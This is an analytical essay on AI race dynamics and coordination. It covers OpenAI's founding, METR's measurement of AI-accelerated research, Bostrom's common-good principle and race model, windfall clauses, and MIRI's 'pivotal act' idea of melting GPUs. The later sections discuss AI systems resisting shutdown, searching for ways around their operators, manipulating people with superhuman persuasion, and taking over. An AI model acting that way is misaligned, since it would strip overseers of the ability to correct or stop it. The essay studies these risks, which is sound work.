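Employees who leave a project take their knowledge with them, and some leave because they don't trust the people in charge. Distrust of a leading project also motivated the founding of OpenAI. In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, then the best-known laboratory trying to build AGI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The following month, Altman proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. He thought a future with power distributed this way seemed safest. OpenAI was announced that December.

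Musk was still afraid of DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and urged his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers. By then OpenAI's founders were already planning to share less. An acquaintance had sent Musk the essay *Should AI Be Open?*, which warned about Dr. Amoral. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, replied in January that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said its name meant that everyone should benefit, and Musk agreed.

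The founders soon had the same fear about one another. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that the control he was asking for would let him create one. Musk left the board in 2018. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

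The emails are good evidence that people who expect one project to dominate may respond by building another. They are only a selection, though, because they became public through a legal fight, and commercial interest would probably have drawn more companies into AI anyway. A single-project plan could also lead outsiders to build rival projects if they distrust whoever is in charge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges a related problem in Anthropic's strategy of setting an example of safe practice that others will copy. The example has more influence if Anthropic leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

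### Could automated research lengthen the lead?

A leader can stay ahead longer by keeping its methods secret and denying chips to its rivals. According to The Decoder, a paper by Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei reaches 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. AI that does AI research could extend the lead much more, because a leader could use each model to build the next one faster.

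The best evidence of such an acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

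The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, a far larger gain than the models' measured progress showed. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes an Anthropic co-founder, who explained that publishing the details might give others "a road map".

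Faster research does not necessarily mean a longer lead. Suppose a rival is six months behind when the leader's pace of research doubles. If the rival never speeds up, then after a year the leader will have made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the rival 12, leaving the rival 18 months behind. But if the rival's pace also doubles once it reaches the level at which the leader's did, it will stay six months behind. As with the shorter doubling times considered earlier, the same lead will then mean a larger gap in capability, but the leader will have no extra time to use it.

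American rivals may be speeding up too. Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a jump in its Gemini models' abilities, Constantin reports, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can keep some of the benefit to itself by using its best models internally before releasing them, which would help the leader most against developers who depend on copying public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include such unreleased models.

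The wider gap with China in late 2026 fits that explanation, but new limits on renting chips and on distillation began to take effect at about the same time, and the public data are not enough to separate the causes. The speed-up could also bring the decisive period closer. A simple extrapolation in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the acceleration compounds and reaches superintelligence within a year. A seven-month lead would then cover more than half of the remaining time, but a leader that slowed down to make its system safe could use up much of that lead before it had a superintelligence.

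## What did Bostrom propose so that projects would join rather than race?

Bostrom wanted projects to agree to share the benefits of superintelligence before anyone knew who would build it first, and to work together where they could. He argued for this in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* and offered the common-good principle as a first step that required no treaty or merger. In later papers, he looked for other ways to give the losers of a race a stake in the winner's success.

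### The argument for collaboration

The chapter begins with what Bostrom calls a race dynamic. If several projects are close to superintelligence and the first to get there will gain a great deal, each has a reason to skimp on safety to improve its chance of winning. In a race between states, one that is falling behind might also attack the leader's laboratories, and a leader that expects this might attack first.

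*Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's post on this part of the book, lists what collaboration should bring. Projects could spend more on safety and share what they learn about it. Progress would be slower, giving everybody more time to respond, and there would be less to fight over. The benefits would probably also go to more people. Bostrom thought that rivals might find it easier than expected to agree on how to divide the benefits, because people usually gain less from each extra unit of wealth. He added that this might change, because extra money would be worth much more if it could buy extra years of life in which to spend it.

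Collaboration could range from two teams pooling their work, to companies merging or investing in each other, to states setting up a joint project. Bostrom distinguished between how many people have a say in a project and how many work on it. In principle, all of humanity could sponsor a project that employs a single scientist. A small staff would make secrets easier to keep, and he thought an international project might need barely achievable security, with its researchers almost completely isolated from the world. Otherwise a leak could give the joint work to whoever had refused to join.

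Bostrom was less sure how collaboration before the development of superintelligence would affect the world afterwards. If the first superintelligence leads to a singleton whether or not projects collaborate, a bitter race could end in a tightly coordinated world, though on the winner's terms. A broad partnership might instead leave several powers in place.

Bostrom thought people should start working toward an agreement early, while they don't yet know who would gain most from it. Suppose two projects each value a share *x* of the benefits at √x, so that the first gains matter most. If each has an even chance of winning everything, racing is worth 0.5 to each and an equal split is worth about 0.71, so both should agree to share. Once one project is 80% likely to win, racing is worth 0.8 to it, and it will refuse any share below 64%. If it is 95% likely to win, it will refuse any share below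 about 90%.

These figures assume that racing is safe. If a race had a 50% chance of ending in a disaster that left both with nothing, and a joint project had no such risk, even the 95% favourite would value racing at 0.475, less than the 0.5 it would get from an equal split. A late agreement therefore depends heavily on whether the leader believes that racing is dangerous.

An early agreement is hard to reach because few governments will negotiate over a technology they do not yet take seriously. Bostrom also worried that an early joint project might speed up AI before anyone knew how to control it. He therefore suggested starting with a moral principle.

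### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety *n* competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is high, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

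"Enmity", written *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Take first the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains εse/µ. But its own AI is now more dangerous, and since it wins one time in *n*, this costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

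s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the stronger team wins by 0.3 to 0, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The result changes if each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. It then chooses

s = c / (e(n − 1) + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. In the example the teams choose 0.4 and 0.25. The stronger team still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 60%, because weaker teams cut more corners and the stronger one has to allow for that.

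If both teams know each other's capability, the stronger team needs only enough of a margin to deter its rival. When it is ahead by Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, which here is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. The weaker team could draw level only by dropping all precautions, and it would gain nothing from an AI that was certain to fail. If *e* falls to 0.5, the stronger team can raise its safety level to 0.6. The weaker team could then draw level with a safety level of 0.3, but it values a 30% chance of succeeding itself no more than a 60% chance of its rival succeeding.

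Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
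| 5 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does making skill more important. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. With enmity e = 0.5 and importance of skill µ = 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

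Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is never lower than when the teams know nothing. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to that state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. By 2026 rivals could compare their models on public tests and see that they were weeks or months apart, which looks more like a race with full information and a small Δ. If Δ is 0.05 and *e* is 1, the winner's safety level is only 0.05. But a company can't tell from today's model scores who will build superintelligence, so the real race only loosely matches the full-information case.

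This finding also makes inspections harder to design. Rivals need to know what the others are doing before they can trust an agreement, but that knowledge could make the race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed.

In the model, the mergers Bostrom proposed reduce the number of teams (*n*), and the promises to share benefits reduce their enmity (*e*). A team that would gain half as much from losing as from winning has an enmity of 0.5. With µ = 1 and no information, that is low enough for two teams to take full precautions. Ten teams would need an enmity of 0.1, so each would have to value a rival's success at 90% of its own.

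The model stops when the first AI is built, and only the winner's precautions count. It leaves out the losers, who in reality could carry on and build an uncontrolled superintelligence a few months later.

### The common-good principle

Bostrom's principle has two clauses. People should develop superintelligence only if the whole human race is to benefit, and the project should serve moral ideals that most people hold in common. The first clause rules out a project that aims to enrich its owners or make one country dominant, even if its AI works perfectly. Without the second, a project could claim to benefit everyone while imposing a private idea of what is good for them.

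The principle concerns a project's purpose more than who runs it. A company, a government or an international body could adopt it, and so could several rivals at once. This makes it easy to endorse, and it might reduce enmity between rivals if they believed one another.

Bostrom's common good principle leaves most of the hard decisions for later. It does not set anyone's share of the benefits, so humanity could benefit as a whole even if some people got almost nothing. People also disagree about which ideals are widely shared and what to do when ideals such as individual freedom and protection from catastrophe conflict. Nobody is responsible for settling these disputes or for punishing a project that breaks its commitments.

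Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, gave a stronger argument for the first clause. A project that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, including people who never agreed to it. Their example is a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If she bears part of the risk, fairness requires that she get a reasonable part of the benefits. They concluded that everyone alive at the time should receive some share.

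They also argued that the share need not be large. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size, 5% of it could pay everybody $40,000 a year. A very rich state could do an enormous amount of good by giving away 0.1% of its income, so the most important thing would be that it gave something. Giving that much would cost the state little, but a rival that receives 0.1% may still feel that it has lost. A minimum income for everyone could satisfy the common-good principle but do little to calm a race between states that want power.

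### The windfall clause

Bostrom suggested that companies apply the principle by adopting a "windfall clause". Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high limit, such as a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that would go to humanity as a whole. Since hardly any company expects to earn so much, the promise would cost almost nothing to make. If many companies made it, people could expect to share the gains whichever company succeeded. States could make a similar promise about any national income above, for instance, 90% of the world's total.

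In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors developed this into a proposal for a binding contract. AI companies would commit to donate part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. They would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The share donated would rise with a company's profits but never exceed half of each additional dollar.

The two versions can distribute very different amounts. Suppose the world economy is worth $100 trillion a year and one company makes a profit of $5 trillion. Bostrom's clause, which applies to profits above $1 trillion, would distribute $4 trillion, or about $500 for each person on Earth. A graduated clause might take 1% of profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion and 20% of those between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. It would distribute $809 billion, or about $100 a person.

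Critics of the 2020 proposal pointed out that a promise that costs a company little today may become expensive just when it matters. An investment that returns 20% before tax might return only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% donation, if the company cannot deduct the donation. Investors might then prefer companies that had not signed, making the more public-spirited companies less likely to win. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggested that companies could pay in shares instead of cash. The critics replied that this would not help much, because a share is worth what its owner can expect to earn from it. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation but thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

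Even a contract without loopholes would give rivals only a share of the money, not a say in how the winner used a superintelligence. A company powerful enough to ignore courts could also ignore the contract.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

The most direct commitment to join another project came from a company, OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, it worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

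In the race model, OpenAI's promise would remove a competitor at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether the other project shared its values, took safety seriously enough and was close to success. The condition is also hard to meet in a tight race. If three companies are a few months apart, each may think it has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and none has to accept that another will succeed first.

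In 2026 it became unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still held. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published that April do not mention stepping aside, and concluded that the company would no longer do so. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise in it. But in a policy agenda from the same month, OpenAI (2026) named the new principles, the first of which is democratisation, as the guide to its work.

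Altman's explanation for the new approach resembles the one he gave when he proposed the company in 2015. According to Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and he thought the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Bostrom also feared a single owner, but he hoped to bring rivals into a common effort, whereas giving the technology to many people leaves their projects separate.

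### Would rivals join, and stay?

A member of the reading group expected everyone to support the common-good principle until somebody gained an advantage, when the leader would be unlikely to share with competitors or enemies. The only hope the commenter saw was to start early and entangle the projects so thoroughly that none could win by cheating. This goes further than Bostrom's principle, because partners who depend on one another's chips, staff or knowledge cannot easily leave, whatever they come to believe about their chances.

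Bostrom's main reply to this worry is to establish the norm early, so that breaking it becomes embarrassing and damaging. OpenAI's history gives that reply little support. The company made its promise in 2018, when it was much smaller, and left it out of its principles once it had become one of the leaders. No rival is known to have met the promise's conditions, so nobody can say that OpenAI broke its word. This is a single case, but it suggests that a voluntary promise can fade without anyone formally withdrawing it.

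Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that the race would look the way Bostrom described it. A highly secret international project makes sense if a few insights could suddenly produce superintelligence, but less so if AI is "a long and incremental slog", because thousands of people in many companies would already know most of what the project was trying to hide. Progress since then supports his view on this point, since it has been fast but has come through a long series of models that competitors soon matched.

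He also questioned whether safety and speed are opposed. Customers may prefer trustworthy systems, many researchers care about safety, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. If so, some precautions would raise a team's score in the race model. A commenter answered that people should concentrate on the cases where incentives do not help, because that is where their efforts can change the outcome. That is a fair reason to plan for a race, but it does not show that Bostrom's model of one is accurate, and a policy designed for the wrong kind of race could do harm. Some precautions evidently help companies compete, since companies in 2026 do sell safety as a feature, but others set them back, as when Anthropic lost part of its lead by holding back Mythos.

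Grace noticed a related problem in the book's account of the race, which treats precautions as only a drawback for the team that takes them. If that were true, no team would take any, even without competitors. But a team that takes over the world also has to live in it, so it has a selfish reason to be careful. She concluded that in many models, teams would take fewer precautions than people want, but more than the bare minimum.

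A software developer in the same discussion objected that an international project would probably be slow, over budget and full of errors. In his experience, the best software comes from small teams who know each other well and work in one office. He suggested that one team could write all the code while outside teams checked it for flaws and could take over the writing if they found one. Bostrom's distinction between sponsors and staff allows for this, since many countries can share control of a project without each sending engineers.

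### From a joint project to shared ownership

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined the opposite of a closed joint project, a policy under which developers publish their code and research. He thought this would do good in the near term but make the final stage of the race closer, because developers with the same algorithms are separated only by computing power and data. A leader who needs six more months to make a finished system controllable might then be unable to take them, and it could not use a safety method that made its AI a hundred times slower. Given the leads measured in 2026, an American company that paused for six months would lose its lead over its American rivals and most of its lead over the Chinese ones.

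Bostrom also gave a reason why merged projects might outpace separate ones. Suppose an AI requires five key ideas, and each of two projects has a 20% chance of finding any one of them in the time available. Working alone and in secret, each has a 0.03% chance of finding all five (0.2^5). If they merge, their chance of finding each idea rises to 36%, and their chance of finding all five to about 0.6%, or 19 times as high. If everyone publishes their ideas, a large group loses most of this advantage, because a small group can add the last idea to those already published. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it assumes that the researchers work as well together as apart.

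Bostrom recommended that developers share safety methods and be open about their goals and how they are governed. He thought code and research might be safe to publish early in development, but not near the end. He admitted that this makes openness a weaker commitment, because a project could stop publishing whenever it liked.

The paper relied less on one big project than chapter 14 did. It recommended smaller ties between developers, who would stay separate. These ties included joint research, pledges to collaborate, common-good principles and shares in one another's companies. A neutral third party could monitor the developers' progress and help settle disputes.

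In the race model, shared ownership lowers enmity. If two companies each own a third of the other, the winner keeps two thirds of its gains and the loser receives one third. The loser gets half as much as the winner, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 if they care only about money. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster then drops from 50% to zero when neither company knows its own or the other's capability. When both know both capabilities, it drops from 67% to 42%, which is still high. Shares would also be less likely to satisfy founders who want fame or power.

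The 2018 paper was broader. Bostrom and colleagues listed qualities that a good plan should have, without recommending any particular organisation. Several of these qualities develop the argument for collaboration, such as the idea that people who do not know who will win should want a form of insurance. They argued that most people would rather be sure of control over their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This reasoning therefore supports sharing power as well as money.

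Another quality, "conditional stabilisation", brought back the idea of a single power as a last resort. If a failure to coordinate would otherwise lead to catastrophe, somebody should be able to prevent it in time. That might require a singleton, intensive worldwide surveillance or strict limits on dangerous knowledge. On this view, it might even be wise to prefer a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage to use if necessary. The common-good principle was meant to make such power unnecessary, or at least to commit its holder in advance to using it for everyone's benefit.

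They also saw that superintelligence could make agreement unreliable. An AI might become persuasive enough to get almost anyone to accept almost any deal. If a leading project used such a system to invite its rivals to join, their consent would mean little. One remedy would be to count consent as valid only if the party giving it had its own capable AI adviser.

In 2025 Bostrom proposed "open global investment", in which one or more existing companies would develop AGI and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host government would set safety rules and reassure investors that it would not seize the companies. The companies would also improve their own governance, and countries could add international agreements where possible. Bostrom considered the model very imperfect, but more practical than a new international project if AGI was close, because investors and courts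 already know how shares work.

The 2025 plan still aims to make losing a race less painful. But in the 2014 proposal the benefits belonged to humanity from the start, whereas under the 2025 plan people would buy much of their stake. A family with no savings could not afford shares and would depend on taxes, aid or a windfall clause. Foreign investors would depend on the host government to respect their property, even after its companies had built something that made the host country far stronger than the investors' own.

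Bostrom had also become more willing to accept several projects. Overlapping shareholders might make the projects less hostile to each other, and government rules might make them safer, but neither would affect a developer who needed no outside money and worked in a country that ignored the rules.

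## What is a pivotal act, and why was it thought necessary?

Bostrom's proposals depend on rivals accepting an offer, but some developers may refuse any offer. The idea of a pivotal act came from asking what a leading project could do about those developers. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concluded that the first project with powerful AI would probably have to use it to prevent everyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world.

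### From a short lead to a single large act

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a conversation published that November. They discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Yudkowsky expected that developers would be able to scale up such a system until it was far more capable than people, and that it would then destroy the world unless they had aligned it.

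Yudkowsky thought that, even in the best case, the period in which very few actors had AGI would last only three months to two years. Those few might agree not to scale it up, but the knowledge would keep spreading. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, he predicted that five other actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the first could. Later ones would need less and less of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere.

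A plan to persuade all of these actors would fail if even one refused. Yudkowsky had already called such "unanimous" strategies unworkable in 2008. If five rivals each independently have a 90% chance of agreeing to stop, the chance that all five agree is 59%. With 20 rivals, it is 12%. Yudkowsky gave no such figures, but he pointed out that some large laboratories had leaders who openly dismissed talk of AI safety, citing Facebook AI Research as an example.

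So somebody has to stop the remaining rivals while few actors have AGI. Yudkowsky reasoned that if people could do this without AI, they could do it now, and he knew of no way they could. The first project would therefore have to use its AGI. Any AGI capable of stopping the rivals would be dangerous, so the project should look for the least dangerous task that would stop them.

The doubts about Yudkowsky's earlier arguments apply here too, since other systems might contain an uncontrolled AGI and governments might stop the rivals by law or treaty. His estimate of the time available looks more plausible. In early 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months, which is close to the bottom of his range, though nobody knows whether that lag will last until AGI.

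### The definition and the dispute over delay

The term "pivotal act" dates from 2015, when it appeared on Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky was writing background material on alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines them as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Curing cancer would not count, because the danger from AI would remain. Potential pivotal acts include making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today and preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies would be a borderline case.

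Arbital warns against stretching the term, because people who want their work to matter can nearly always find some connection. A researcher might argue that a paper on unemployed truck drivers helps prevent an AI arms race, since unemployment slows growth and slow growth makes countries more hostile. Arbital uses a version of Yudkowsky's deck of cards, in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace a disastrous one. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal.

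The original definition also covered disasters, so an AI destroying humanity would have counted as a pivotal event. This caused confusion because destroying the world may be far easier than saving it, so asking for the easiest pivotal act could produce very different answers. On 16 November 2021, the day after the Ngo conversation came out, an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, restricted the term to beneficial acts. The page now calls the harmful events existential catastrophes.

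People disagreed about whether delaying AGI is enough to count as a pivotal act. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), the forum writer Raemon complained that people used the term for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can be pivotal if people have a way to use the time. If a second plan would save humanity provided that humanity survived for six years after AGI, a six-year delay would be enough. Another commenter's standard example of a pivotal act was to delay AGI by ten years and solve alignment in the meantime. This commenter expected alignment to become much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but not easy enough to solve within a six-month lead.

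In a 2021 online discussion, people argued over a cruder example, a nuclear attack on every chip factory in the world. One participant said this would not be pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation or learn to run AGI on old chips. Another replied that if AI were going to kill everybody within six months to two years, ten more years would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

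Nobody can measure effects a billion years from now, so in practice whether an act counts as pivotal depends on how long alignment will take. A ten-year delay is enough if the work takes eight years, but not if it takes 15. The acts Yudkowsky favoured would hold AGI back for as long as necessary, so nobody would have to guess how long the work will take.

### Melting the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to melt all the world's GPUs, the graphics processors that developers use to train and run most advanced AI. In the 2021 version, an AGI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy the chips. A participant in the online discussion added that the machines would have to prevent people from connecting new GPUs into large systems, or the act would cause only a costly delay.

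He offered this as an illustration of scale and said he did not plan to do it. The machines would have to work safely throughout the complicated outdoor world, which would make them needlessly hard to align. In *AGI Ruin* he called the example a mild overestimate of how much power a project would need. If it were not an overestimate, he added, it would be the smallest sufficient act, and he could no longer say he did not advocate it.

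The example also shows how politically unacceptable he expects any pivotal act to be. He told Ngo that he had an easier but equally unacceptable act in mind, which he did not describe. This makes the argument hard to check, because other people can estimate how difficult it would be to melt every GPU but not how much easier the undisclosed act would be.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe. He asks how a proposal would help align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. In his experience, the system usually turns out to be either incapable of anything that powerful or not easy to align.

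### A limited system for a single task

Looking for the least dangerous task that would be sufficient changed the goal of alignment research. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose aims would stay good for people however much it improved itself. For a pivotal act, the builders need a system that does one job without killing everyone and leaves the larger decisions to people. Arbital describes the problem as finding a pivotal act such that an AI that does it, but doesn't do certain other things, is much safer to build. An "AI" that can do nothing important, such as Google Maps or a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, is easy to make safe.

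MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of Yudkowsky's list, contrasts two kinds of system. A "sovereign" would want exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so people could safely let it run everything without being able to stop it. A "corrigible" AGI would not share all of humanity's values, but it would let people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky thought human values were far too complicated for anyone to build a sovereign on the first try. He considered a corrigible system somewhat less hopeless but still unworkable with known methods, because an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. MIRI had tried and failed to write a consistent formula for an agent that would let people switch it off.

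His minimum standard was an AGI that carried out the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought almost all of the difficulty lay in getting the chance that it would kill everyone below near-certainty.

In one of Arbital's examples of how a limited system might help, the builders forbid an AI to model human minds in detail, but it can still design a device that scans brains and runs them on computers. The builders use the device to copy 50 researchers and run the copies 10,000 times faster than normal human speed. In six months, each copy would have 5,000 years to work on alignment. The copies might still fail, but they would no longer be racing rivals who think as fast as they do.

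MIRI (2017) set out a fuller strategy in a fundraising post, reasoning backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity needs a stable period to decide, without being rushed, what it wants in the long run. Before that, somebody has to end what MIRI called the acute risk period, when some actor could build an uncontrolled superintelligence and nothing reliably stops it. MIRI thought this would require a new technology, and that the most likely way to get it in time was to have AGI carry out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks.

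The AGI should be "minimal", with only the capabilities those tasks require. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that developers should still put as much work into safety as they can, but should also keep the system limited because every extra capability is another thing that could go wrong. Suppose each capability has an independent 10% chance of containing a fatal mistake. A system that needs three capabilities would have a 73% chance of containing no such mistakes, compared with 35% for a system that needs ten.

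MIRI also described the project it hoped would do this. It would have excellent security, keep its research private, give alignment a high priority and understand in detail how its system worked. It would also have a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. Its leaders would all understand the danger, and nontechnical managers would be unable to stop the technical leaders from deleting the code. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions.

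Some readers thought this was MIRI's own plan to build AGI. Bensinger said it was the course of events that would surprise MIRI least if things went well, and that MIRI's role was to help future developers choose designs they could align. MIRI also thought less likely routes deserved some effort. One reader noticed that MIRI had once talked about building a sovereign directly and now seemed to want one or two limited systems first, and complained that MIRI had never explained the change.

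### Is there a weak pivotal act?

A project would be much safer if it could stop its rivals with a weak AI, one too limited to do great harm even if its aims were wrong. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky denied that this is possible, claiming that no act meets three conditions at once: an AI weak enough to be safe can do it, it would prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and people cannot already do it without AI.

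Yudkowsky argued that rivals do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the project's own staff. A system that can overcome them must therefore think of things that the staff cannot, so the staff cannot fully check its plans. The staff also cannot make a thousand practice attempts at an act like melting all GPUs, because other people would notice the first failures. The system would have to behave well in a dangerous situation after training only in safe ones. He compared such a system to a nuclear reactor core that melts down unless its design actively prevents it.

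He also said that people had looked for a weak pivotal act and found none. One way to judge his claim is to look at the acts they have suggested.

Ngo suggested in 2021 that an AI might monitor all AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Alternatively, it might produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs that convinced the most important decision-makers to restrict progress.

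Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept enough monitoring, and that any amount they did accept would fail once the knowledge had spread. He also thought the AI would contribute little, and asked why people did not set up the monitoring now, though he added that nobody should try because it would backfire. He thought convincing the decision-makers would require superhuman manipulation, which he considered almost the worst ability to try to align.

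His answer on monitoring is reasonable but incomplete, since governments that cannot agree today might agree if AI made inspections cheaper or helped them reveal fewer secrets. His answer on persuasion is weaker, because demonstrations that scientists can repeat and proofs they can check can persuade without manipulating anyone. Still, good evidence might not persuade every government, and one that ignored it could go ahead.

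An AI that proves theorems is the clearest candidate for a safe system. Yudkowsky agreed that such an AI might combine many shallow patterns to prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, without becoming a dangerous general thinker. A simple program could then check the proof. If aliens offered a safe superintelligence in exchange for that proof, he said, building the AI would be a plausible way to save the world. But nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would have a comparable effect. Yudkowsky told Ngo he would be extremely interested in one, and Arbital invites readers to look for a use for an AI that only proves theorems. His claim is therefore not a logical necessity, and one good idea could refute it.

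A narrow engineering system is harder to judge. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins and poses no danger of taking over. Yudkowsky accepted that a successor to AlphaFold might design molecular machines just as safely if the task required no new kind of thinking. He thought it would, but he called a safe specialized system of this sort one of the more plausible miracles.

LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, an index of posts on the subject, includes a 2024 question about whether bacteria that decompose metal would be a weak pivotal act. Such bacteria might destroy computers, but unless they attacked only computers, they would also destroy much else, including bridges and hospitals, so an AI that is safe to run can still produce something dangerous to release.

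*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists this claim among the points that most divided the team, along with the claim that any system capable of a pivotal act must operate in a dangerous way. None of the candidates above clearly refutes Yudkowsky, but the failure to find a weak act in a few years is limited evidence that none exists. Judging each candidate alone also ignores the possibility that several weak measures together would be enough.

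### Ngo's doubts about dangerous intelligence

More broadly, Ngo doubted that an AI has to become dangerous before it becomes useful enough. He suggested that an AI trained to make predictions and answer questions might understand the world better than people do without wanting to change it. People seek power partly because evolution rewarded it, and an AI with a different history might not. If so, AI could do much of the work on alignment before anyone built a system able to take over.

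Yudkowsky replied that training an AI to be very good at driving red cars also gives it almost everything it needs to drive blue ones. In the same way, he argued, an AI that can search for solutions to hard scientific problems has most of what it needs to search for ways around its operators. He thought AI that did alignment research would be especially dangerous, because it would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He would rather have it design microscopic machines, which he considered deadly but less so.

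Ngo then distinguished an AI that describes a plan from one that carries it out. Yudkowsky agreed that the first might be slightly safer but thought a single line of code could turn it into the second. Ngo asked whether training could make a system spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators.

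Some of this disagreement was about how capable the system would be. Yudkowsky thought an AI with the general ability of a not very bright person, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. But he could not think of anything an AI barely smarter than people could do to end the danger except build a Friendly AI, and an AI would already have to be fully aligned to do that.

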